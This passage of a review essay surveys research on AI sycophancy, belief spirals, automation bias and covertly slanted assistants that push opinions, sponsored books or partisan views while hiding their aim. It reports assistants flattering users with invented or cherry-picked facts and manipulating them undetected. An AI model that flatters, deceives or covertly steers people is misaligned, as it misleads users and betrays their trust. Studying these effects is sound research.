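A simpler case shows why this helps. Suppose she knows that π is 50% and that the assistant invents claims when it needs to. When she says "dangerous", the assistant will agree 80% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 70% of the time if they are safe. Its agreement now multiplies her odds by only 80/70, or about 1.14, so it would take 35 agreements in a row to raise her belief from 50% to 99%. Disagreement still divides her odds by 1.5, because a sycophant has no reason to fake it.

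In the simulations, users who knew about sycophancy were much less likely to spiral. An informed user still spiralled more often with an assistant that made things up than with an impartial one when π was between 10% and 50%. The risk fell from 60% upward, because replies that follow the user's opinions so closely are easy to recognise. The user then discounts almost everything the assistant says and stays near 50:50, which is safe, but she learns nothing.

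An informed user had more trouble detecting sycophancy when the assistant was limited to true facts. Her risk was above the impartial baseline at every sycophancy rate from 20% up, and it kept rising with the rate. This assistant was more dangerous to her than one that invents facts, although it is the safer of the two for a trusting user. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts leaves fainter statistical traces than inventing them, and the shares in the table above support this explanation. When sycophantic, an assistant that invents facts never contradicts her, while one limited to true facts contradicts a false opinion 36% of the time, which is closer to an impartial assistant's 60%.

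If the user's picture of the assistant is accurate, the remaining risk is small. Probability theory implies that at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible, can ever take her from even odds to 99% confidence in the false claim. Chandra and colleagues answer that even small increases in risk matter when a billion people use a product. Real users are also less well informed than this one, and suspicion alone may not protect them. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose spirals were reported in newspapers, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but carried on.

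### How a judge can be steered knowingly

Someone who knows a source's strategy can still be harmed by it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a case economists have studied. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no evidence she would acquit everyone.

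The prosecutor decides what investigation to run and must report its result honestly. If 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, his best choice is an investigation that flags all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of those flagged are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. She knows exactly how he designed the investigation, and still has no better response to its results.

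Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor because the judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all cases, must equal the 30% she started with. She ends up at 50% in 60 cases and 0% in the other 40, which gives that average. But he only needs to bring as many cases as possible to the point where she convicts. Her verdicts are right in 70 of 100 cases, as often as if she had acquitted everyone, but the errors are now innocent people convicted instead of guilty people set free.

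The prosecutor is only loosely comparable to an assistant. He has a fixed goal, while a sycophantic assistant backs whatever the user last said. He also commits to an investigation before he knows what it will find. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a policy that an outsider could verify, so an older model called cheap talk, in which the adviser is free to say anything, fits them better. Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the adviser wants the listener's estimate to be slightly too high. A rational listener can then believe only vague statements. If the adviser wants the estimate to be 0.01 too high, its advice can tell the listener only which of at most seven ranges the number falls in. If it wants the estimate to be 0.12 too high, the listener can learn only whether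 the number is above or below 0.26.

Training fixes much of an assistant's behaviour before anyone asks it a question, which is a commitment of a sort. But users can't inspect that training the way the judge can see how the prosecutor designed his investigation.

### Adding other sources of evidence

The results for trusting users rest on several assumptions. The trusting user reasons perfectly, but from the false premise that the assistant is impartial, and a stubborn person who ignores chatbots would be safer than she is. So she is not quite the upper limit on people's resistance that Chandra and colleagues present her as, and her vulnerability does not quite imply that ordinary people should be vulnerable too. She also treats every reply as fresh evidence, whereas a real user might notice the same study coming up again. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that the model reduces complex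 beliefs to a yes-or-no question, and that nobody knows how often such spirals happen to real people.

The most important assumption is that all the evidence comes through the assistant. Suppose the user also comes across independent facts, each with the same 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth. Each fact then moves her an average of 1/5 of a step toward the truth (3/5 − 2/5). If she voices the false belief, an assistant that is always sycophantic and invents facts moves her a full step the other way with every reply, so she would need five outside facts per reply to offset this. If the assistant were limited to true facts, she would need about three outside facts for every two replies.

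A strong check can offset hours of conversation, though casual reading may not. One piece of evidence that is 100 times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true cancels eleven confirming replies.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, build outside evidence into an extension of the model. They track the logarithm of the odds, H, which is zero when the user is undecided. For a user with no initial leaning, and before any outside evidence, it changes at the rate

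dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The term aH is the feedback, where a combines how strongly the assistant echoes the user with how much she enjoys flattery. The other term is her tendency to drift back toward the middle, which grows quickly as her view becomes more extreme. If a is less than 2r, she returns to being undecided. If a is greater than 2r, any slight leaning grows until the two terms balance. When a is 4r, she settles at about 90% confidence.

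In this model, strong and authentic evidence can reverse the false belief. Making an assistant use trusted sources helps if it invents evidence, but much less if it cherry-picks, because its choice of sources becomes part of the feedback. Nobody has measured a or r in real people, so people can't yet use the model to tell how close they are to the tipping point.

The same paper proposes a test in which a user who is still undecided opens several separate conversations, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest. If the evidence the assistant presents changes to match the user's leaning, the assistant may be sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths give the everyday example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter, and note that it is likely to agree either way.

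A single pair of conversations would raise many false alarms. With Chandra and colleagues' numbers and one reply per conversation, an impartial assistant would appear to side with the user both times in 24% of trials by chance. An always-sycophantic assistant limited to true facts would do so in 54% of trials, and one that invents facts would do so every time. Several pairs would distinguish these assistants more reliably.

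Other people may also correct a person's false beliefs. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, note that earlier models leave them out, and simulate networks of people who influence each other while each also talks to an assistant. Contact alone did not correct the simulated population's beliefs, since neighbours who share an error confirm it. The population recovered when a few well-connected people, whom the paper calls teachers, learned the truth and passed it on. The teachers are useful because they ignore everyone else's opinions, and the model assumes this independence.

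Models can also leave out ways an assistant makes matters worse. According to the same paper, an extension by Gallacher lets the assistant grow more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral, whereas Chandra and colleagues' assistant reacts only to the user's latest opinion. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted statistical models to 390,447 messages from 19 people whose chats showed delusional thinking. It found that an assistant's own earlier delusional messages had the largest cumulative influence on what it wrote later. A model in which the user and assistant influenced each other also fitted the messages better than one in which the assistant only echoed the user. This supports the feedback loop, but the order of messages can't prove cause, and many of these people had come forward because they felt that chatbots had harmed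 them.

### When the assistant learns from its users

Outside evidence may fail to protect a population even when everyone receives it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people who are all estimating the same number. At every step, each person takes their own new measurements, which are accurate on average, and tells a shared assistant what they believe. The assistant combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly contains their own opinion from the step before. They therefore count the same evidence twice, pass the inflated confidence back to the assistant, and then count it again.

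Whether this corrupts the group's beliefs depends on how much the parties trust each other. Let N be the number of people plus the one assistant, λ₁ the weight that the assistant gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the assistant's. If

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong value. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to exceed one tenth. Above the threshold the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while honest measurements add to it only one at a time, so early errors become too heavy to shift. In 15 simulated runs with the left-hand side at 1.1, every group settled on a false value. At 0.9, the groups converged on the truth.

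For large populations, the threshold is less alarming than it looks, because people and assistants may give each voice less weight as the number of voices grows. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking, and abilities that AI systems acquire without human opinions, counteract the loop. They looked for signs of the loop in real ChatGPT conversations and found that the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after some new model releases, though in some cases it rose. A drop is consistent with the hypothesis, but it could also happen because users converged on true beliefs.

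## Experiments on following wrong advice

The mathematical models assume a value for how much weight a user gives to each reply. Researchers can measure this in real people by planting errors in an automated source's advice and counting how many people follow them. Psychologists were running such experiments with flight simulators in the 1990s, and the term "automation bias" comes from their work.

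### Errors in a simulated cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The details are in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA.

The 80 participants were students, not pilots. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

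The aid failed to announce six of the events. Missing a problem because an aid did not report it is an error of omission. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other events, the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted. Following such a recommendation is an error of commission, and participants made this error an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong recommendations.

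Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the results as a warning about cockpit design, but the aid also helped. On the other 88 events, participants with the aid responded correctly 83 times on average, compared with 72 for those without it. The aid led to about six fewer correct responses on the 12 events where it failed, so over all 100 events the aided group averaged 88.7 correct responses and the unaided group 83.7. The summary of the published article reports that the unaided group did better, which is true only of the events where the aid failed. In a real cockpit, however, one missed alarm could matter more than many correct button presses.

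Participants guessed that the aid had announced 81% of events when it had announced 94%, so exaggerated trust does not explain these errors. They may have stopped looking at the gauges, or looked and discounted what they saw.

In a 2010 review of such research, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did here.

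### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

People who consult an AI assistant often have no other task besides thinking about the question. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this situation in three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender."

Participants tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

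The first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, had these results:

| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Advice followed, when consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The figure of 79.8% overstates how many people the assistant misled, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. A better measure is the drop in the share of puzzles solved, from 45.8% when people worked alone to 31.5% when the assistant was wrong. Participants consulted the assistant on only about 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it had no effect on the rest, wrong advice led them to miss a puzzle they would have solved in about 27 of every 100 consultations. By the same calculation, right advice led them to solve a puzzle they would have missed in about 46 of every 100.

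Access to the assistant raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although the assistant was wrong about half the time. Their accuracy rose by only about five points, so they became more overconfident. In the third experiment, participants reported their confidence after each puzzle and were about as confident when the assistant had been wrong as when it had been right.

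The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered the success rate of people working alone from 47% to 33%, but those who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about as often (72%, compared with 75% without a time limit). Among participants who used the assistant at least twice, those in a hurry solved 71% of puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. With correct advice, they therefore did much better than unhurried people working alone, though people who chose to use the assistant may have differed from those who did not.

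In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for other participants. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. A standard measure of this ability, d′, was about 1.2 for them and 0.3 for the others when calculated from these averages. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, and users of real assistants seldom get feedback so quickly.

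The incentives and feedback also made people better at solving puzzles alone, which complicates the result. Participants who received them solved 64% of puzzles without the assistant and 46% when the assistant gave wrong advice. The other participants solved 42% and 31%. Wrong advice therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 points for the motivated participants and about 12 for the others, so there is no sign that motivation made it less harmful.

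Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people who couldn't answer a question would say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants could always decline to answer. The six questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the language model used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

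In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, paid | With AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live assistant | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Prepared AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Confidence ratings added | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
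| Payment rule shown with every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Unpaid participants with the AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. They were also far more confident, at 76 out of 100 compared with 30. The AI led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to questions they would otherwise have answered with "I don't know". In the fourth experiment, unpaid participants without the AI were correct on 41% of the questions they attempted, compared with 11% for those with it.

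Payment made people consult the AI less and modestly improved their accuracy when it was available. But even paid participants answered too often. With equal rewards and penalties, answering makes sense only if one is more than 50% sure. In the fourth experiment, paid participants lost on average about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it. Larger sums might have made people more careful. Marcoccia and colleagues point to earlier work by Skitka's group in which holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced errors of commission.

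Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know it was. The researchers also tried three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, and all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models had some reason to expect a correct answer. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, they would mostly be replacing "I don't know" with correct answers.

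### Doctors given faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to half of the doctors.

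About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Those who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether those given faulty advice would have done better with no advice.

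*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different levels of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

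| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results are consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that expertise does not remove automation bias, although experience did reduce it. When suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell by about 37 percentage points among the most experienced radiologists and by 60 among the least experienced.

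### When checking makes things worse

The main objection to the recent experiments is that their assistants were wrong far more often than current ones usually are. The advice was wrong on half of the puzzles, half of the trial's medical cases and nearly all of the film questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the five best models answered 96% to 98% of a set of simple questions correctly on a single try. People used to such accuracy may follow an assistant for good reason, and then do badly when an experimenter makes it unreliable.

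In the first experiment, participants with access to the unreliable assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over right and wrong advice, compared with 46% for those without it. By these figures, access would lower the average score only if the assistant were wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles. If it were right on 95% of them and people used it in the same way, they would solve about 69%.

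Checking an accurate assistant can also do harm. Suppose an assistant is right 95 times in 100, and a user reviews every answer. If she corrects half of the errors but overturns 5% of the right answers, she adds more errors than she removes.

1. Of the 95 right answers, she keeps 90.25 and spoils 4.75.
2. Of the five wrong answers, she corrects 2.5.
3. She ends up with 92.75 right answers, fewer than the 95 she would have had without checking anything.

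More generally, if the assistant's accuracy is a, and the user corrects a share c of its errors and overturns a share w of its right answers, her score is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Checking answers improves on accepting them all only when c/w is greater than a/(1 − a). If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the user must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. The table shows how this requirement changes with the assistant's accuracy for a user who corrects half of all errors.

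| Assistant's accuracy | Score if she also overturns 5% of right answers | Share of right answers she can overturn and still break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 86% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 92.75% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 94.55% | 0.5% |

The participants in the puzzle experiments fell well short of a ratio of 19. In the first experiment, they rejected 20.2% of wrong advice and 7.3% of right advice, a ratio of about 2.8. At those rates, they would have done better than accepting all the advice only if the assistant were less than about 73% accurate, even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to the correct answer. For the participants with incentives and feedback, the limit would be about 84%. These limits are rough, because people might reject less advice from a more accurate assistant.

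The calculation gives a better result for checks that use an outside source. The opinion writer who looks up the neighbouring town's trade figures will seldom replace a correct number with a wrong one. If she corrected half of the errors this way and overturned only 0.5% of the right answers, her score would rise from 95% to about 97%, though the checking would take her time.

### Rejecting good advice

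People also sometimes reject good advice. In 2015, before chatbots became common, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants could rely on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person. Those who had watched the model forecast and make some mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

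By contrast, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. The results may differ because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail. Most people in the AI experiments received no feedback, so they had little chance to develop an aversion. But the puzzle-solvers who did get feedback followed correct advice slightly more often than the others, so seeing errors doesn't always make people reject an AI's advice.

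Doctors may also rely too little on AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors with access may have rejected correct suggestions, or they may have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

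### Why rare errors are easy to miss

The calculation for the 95%-accurate assistant treats all errors as equally harmful. Checking corrected 2.5 errors and introduced 4.75, so it would be worthwhile if the corrected errors would have done the user more than about twice as much harm, on average, as the introduced ones. For example, someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together could be poisoned if she accepts a wrong "yes", but may only have to wait to ask a pharmacist if she rejects a correct one.

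People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task modelled on airport screening, in which volunteers searched images of cluttered bags for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in 100 did.

Wolfe and colleagues found in later experiments that the volunteers had become readier to answer that there was no tool, though they could still tell tools from other objects about as well as before. In signal detection terms, their threshold for saying "yes" had risen while d′ had barely changed. A higher threshold is a sensible way to get the most answers right when nearly all bags are harmless, but a bad one if a missed weapon matters far more than a needless search. A user who stops questioning a reliable assistant may likewise be missing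 more errors to avoid needless checks, without having considered how serious those errors could be.

Checking an assistant's claims is not much like searching a picture, so the figures may not apply. The flight simulator is a closer comparison, and its aid was right most of the time. Participants without the aid had to spot all 100 events themselves, while those with it had to spot only the six it failed to announce, and they missed 41% of those six. Skitka and colleagues did not vary how often the aid failed, so their experiment can't show how much of this was due to the failures being rare and how much to participants waiting for announcements.

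Rare errors would be easier to catch if users knew where to expect them. Kelly and colleagues tested AI models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in groups of four close variants. The top five models scored 96–98% on single tries, but an average of 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time. The models' results are close to this, which suggests that many of their errors are scattered rather than confined to a few hard questions, and so a correct answer to one question is a poor guarantee of a correct answer to a similar one.

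The researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the error rates don't represent everyday use. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception. Users who know this can check answers about images more carefully than answers about text, which should catch more errors than spreading the same effort evenly.

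## Experiments with a secretly slanted assistant

An assistant's suggestions can all be true and still be slanted, so looking up the facts, which can correct a wrong answer, may not reveal the slant. Several research teams have tested whether people notice a slant by secretly setting up an assistant to favour one side of an issue, or certain products, and afterwards asking its users whether it had seemed biased.

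### Writing suggestions that take a side

In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues published an experiment that became a model for later ones. Their 1,506 participants wrote at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post that asked whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept a suggestion one word at a time with the tab key.

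The software added a hidden instruction to each participant's text before sending it to GPT-3. For about half of the assistant's users, the instruction was to explain why social media is good for society, and for the others, why it is bad. When a participant argued strongly for the opposite side, GPT-3's suggestions supported the participant's side instead, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, human judges rated 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested as supporting the intended side.

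People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The researchers estimated that the favourable assistant made participants about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and that the critical one made them about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains part of the effect, which was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the task, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

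Their opinions moved too, though less. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction. Both effects were around a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small.

Those who had used an assistant then rated whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Among people whose view the assistant shared, 10% disagreed, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. More than half of the latter group still agreed. Among participants who shared the assistant's view, 34% thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 20% of those who did not.

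The 10% figure is less surprising than it looks, because an ordinary autocomplete tool follows the writer's opinion, as GPT-3 did until the researchers stopped it. If someone who likes social media gets suggestions that praise it, the slanted tool behaves almost exactly like an unslanted one, so she has very little to notice. Someone who dislikes social media can see that the suggestions contradict her own sentences.

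The two groups are also hard to separate. The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because stating an opinion beforehand might have made people stick to it. The assistant had slightly shifted those answers. Some people it persuaded may have remembered agreeing with it all along, which would put them in the group that noticed least.

### Influence without accepting a word

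In March 2026, some of the same researchers published a larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all meant to favour the tests. Others read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without an assistant. The final survey included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose. On a five-point scale, people who used the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point more favourable to the tests than people who wrote alone.

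Reading the list had a weaker effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant influences people partly by leading them to work its viewpoints into their own writing. The comparison fits that explanation, but the two groups also differed in timing. One group read the list once, before writing, while the other saw suggestions when they paused and might have been looking for something to say.

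About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted as well. They may not have been typical, since they chose to refuse its suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from its position, and comparing them with everyone who wrote alone would understate how far they moved. A user can also reject a suggestion's wording but adopt its idea. The opinion writer could ignore a suggestion about the neighbouring town's trade, then make the same point in her own words.

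The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks in advance so that it would not have to rely on their memories. Its 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant, by now running on GPT-4, continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Users' attitudes moved towards the assistant's side, while those of the comparison group did not. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

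Some participants in this experiment read a warning about the assistant's bias before writing, and others learned of it right after. Neither message measurably reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

It is less clear how specific these messages were. Dolan describes them as explicit warnings about bias, while Science News compares one to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The researchers' own article, quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, says they were inspired by messages in real AI applications. If they were as general as the ChatGPT notice, the result shows that standard disclaimers are weak, but not that people would ignore a warning that named the side the assistant favoured.

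A more specific warning might also have little effect, and reasonably so, because the death penalty argument could still be right even though it came from a biased source. To correct for the slant, a participant would need the arguments that the assistant left out, which a warning about bias does not provide.

### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

An assistant may also favour a product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they could have it afterwards. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books it showed each person and treated them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and people choosing at random would have taken one 20% of the time.

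The experiment had five versions:

- a search engine that listed sponsored books first;
- a chatbot that displayed sponsored books first but used the catalogue's own description for every book;
- a chatbot with hidden instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books;
- the same persuasive chatbot, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book;
- a chatbot with hidden instructions to persuade people and to keep them from noticing.

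Each chatbot ran on one of five models, chosen at random. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The researchers found no significant differences between the models.

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured.

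| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any steering | Share of the books they named that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot had little effect on what people chose, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them had a large effect. The main failure was in noticing the steering, which only 22.3% of the persuasive chatbot's users reported. Those who did could usually identify the promoted books, since 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues also combine whether users reported steering and which books they named into one score, which is zero for anyone who reported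 no steering. The average score was 17.9% for the persuasive chatbot and 9.5% for the one that hid its aim.

About 11% of people reported steering by the search engine or the neutral chatbot, where the only thing to notice was the order of the books. Most of the books they named were not sponsored, so many of these people were probably guessing, and the 11% can serve as a rough false-alarm rate. The persuasive chatbot was reported for steering by 22.3% of people, compared with 10.7% for the neutral chatbot. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5, which is better than chance but poor.

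The results also support a stronger conclusion than most experiments of this kind: some people were swayed without reporting it. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the instruction to persuade led at least 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book, but only 22 in 100 reported any steering. Even if all 22 were among those swayed, another 12 in 100 must have been swayed and reported nothing, though sampling error makes the exact number uncertain. The same subtraction proves nothing about the chatbot that hid its aim, which swayed about 14 in 100 while 15 in 100 reported steering. Most of those 15, however, would probably have reported it anyway.

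### What labels and concealment changed

With labels and an advance warning, 55.5% of people chose sponsored books, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 4, so a useful reduction is also possible. The researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, which makes the comparison slightly weaker than one within a single experiment.

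Only 39.9% of the people who saw labels reported any steering, even though all of them had received a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books and saw a label on each one. Salvi and colleagues suggest that they noticed the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Alternatively, some people may not consider openly labelled advertising to be bias. If so, the question measures disapproval as well as noticing, and may have missed some people in the other groups who noticed the promotion but thought it normal.

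Users of the chatbot that hid its aim reported being steered at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the neutral chatbot's users. But hiding the aim also lost the imaginary sponsor more than half of the extra sponsored choices that open persuasion had produced. Even so, 40.7% of the users with the concealed chatbot chose a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance.

The transcripts suggest why the persuasion was hard to see. Nearly all sponsored books received glowing language, and their descriptions were 67 words longer on average than those of other books. But people's choices were more closely related to how the chatbot described the other books. People were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the others or described them flatly. A shopper who has not read a book cannot tell that its description is unfairly dull. These are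 correlations, because the experiment left the choice of techniques in each conversation to the models.

It is harder to say whether the persuasion did any harm. Participants could give up their book for a $1 bonus, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between versions. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by one point in the search group. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced participants. But more than 60% of people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, so the choice can't have mattered much to most of them. They might examine a recommendation for a laptop or a pension more carefully. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up online, which ruled out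 the easiest way to check the chatbot's claims.

### Political chatbots

People may be more alert to political slant than to a sales pitch. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States to talk to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Its hidden instructions were to answer as a "radical left US Democrat", a "radical right US Republican" or a neutral citizen, and to avoid words that would reveal this.

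In one task, participants stated their opinions on two little-known policies before and after learning about them. The policies used included covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and zoning for buildings with several homes. One Republican began by agreeing with such zoning. The conservative chatbot raised crowding, traffic, property values and the character of neighbourhoods. The participant thanked it for "great points" and ended up strongly disagreeing with the zoning. The chatbot's objections were ordinary ones, and the participant could not have told from them that a different chatbot might have talked about rents.

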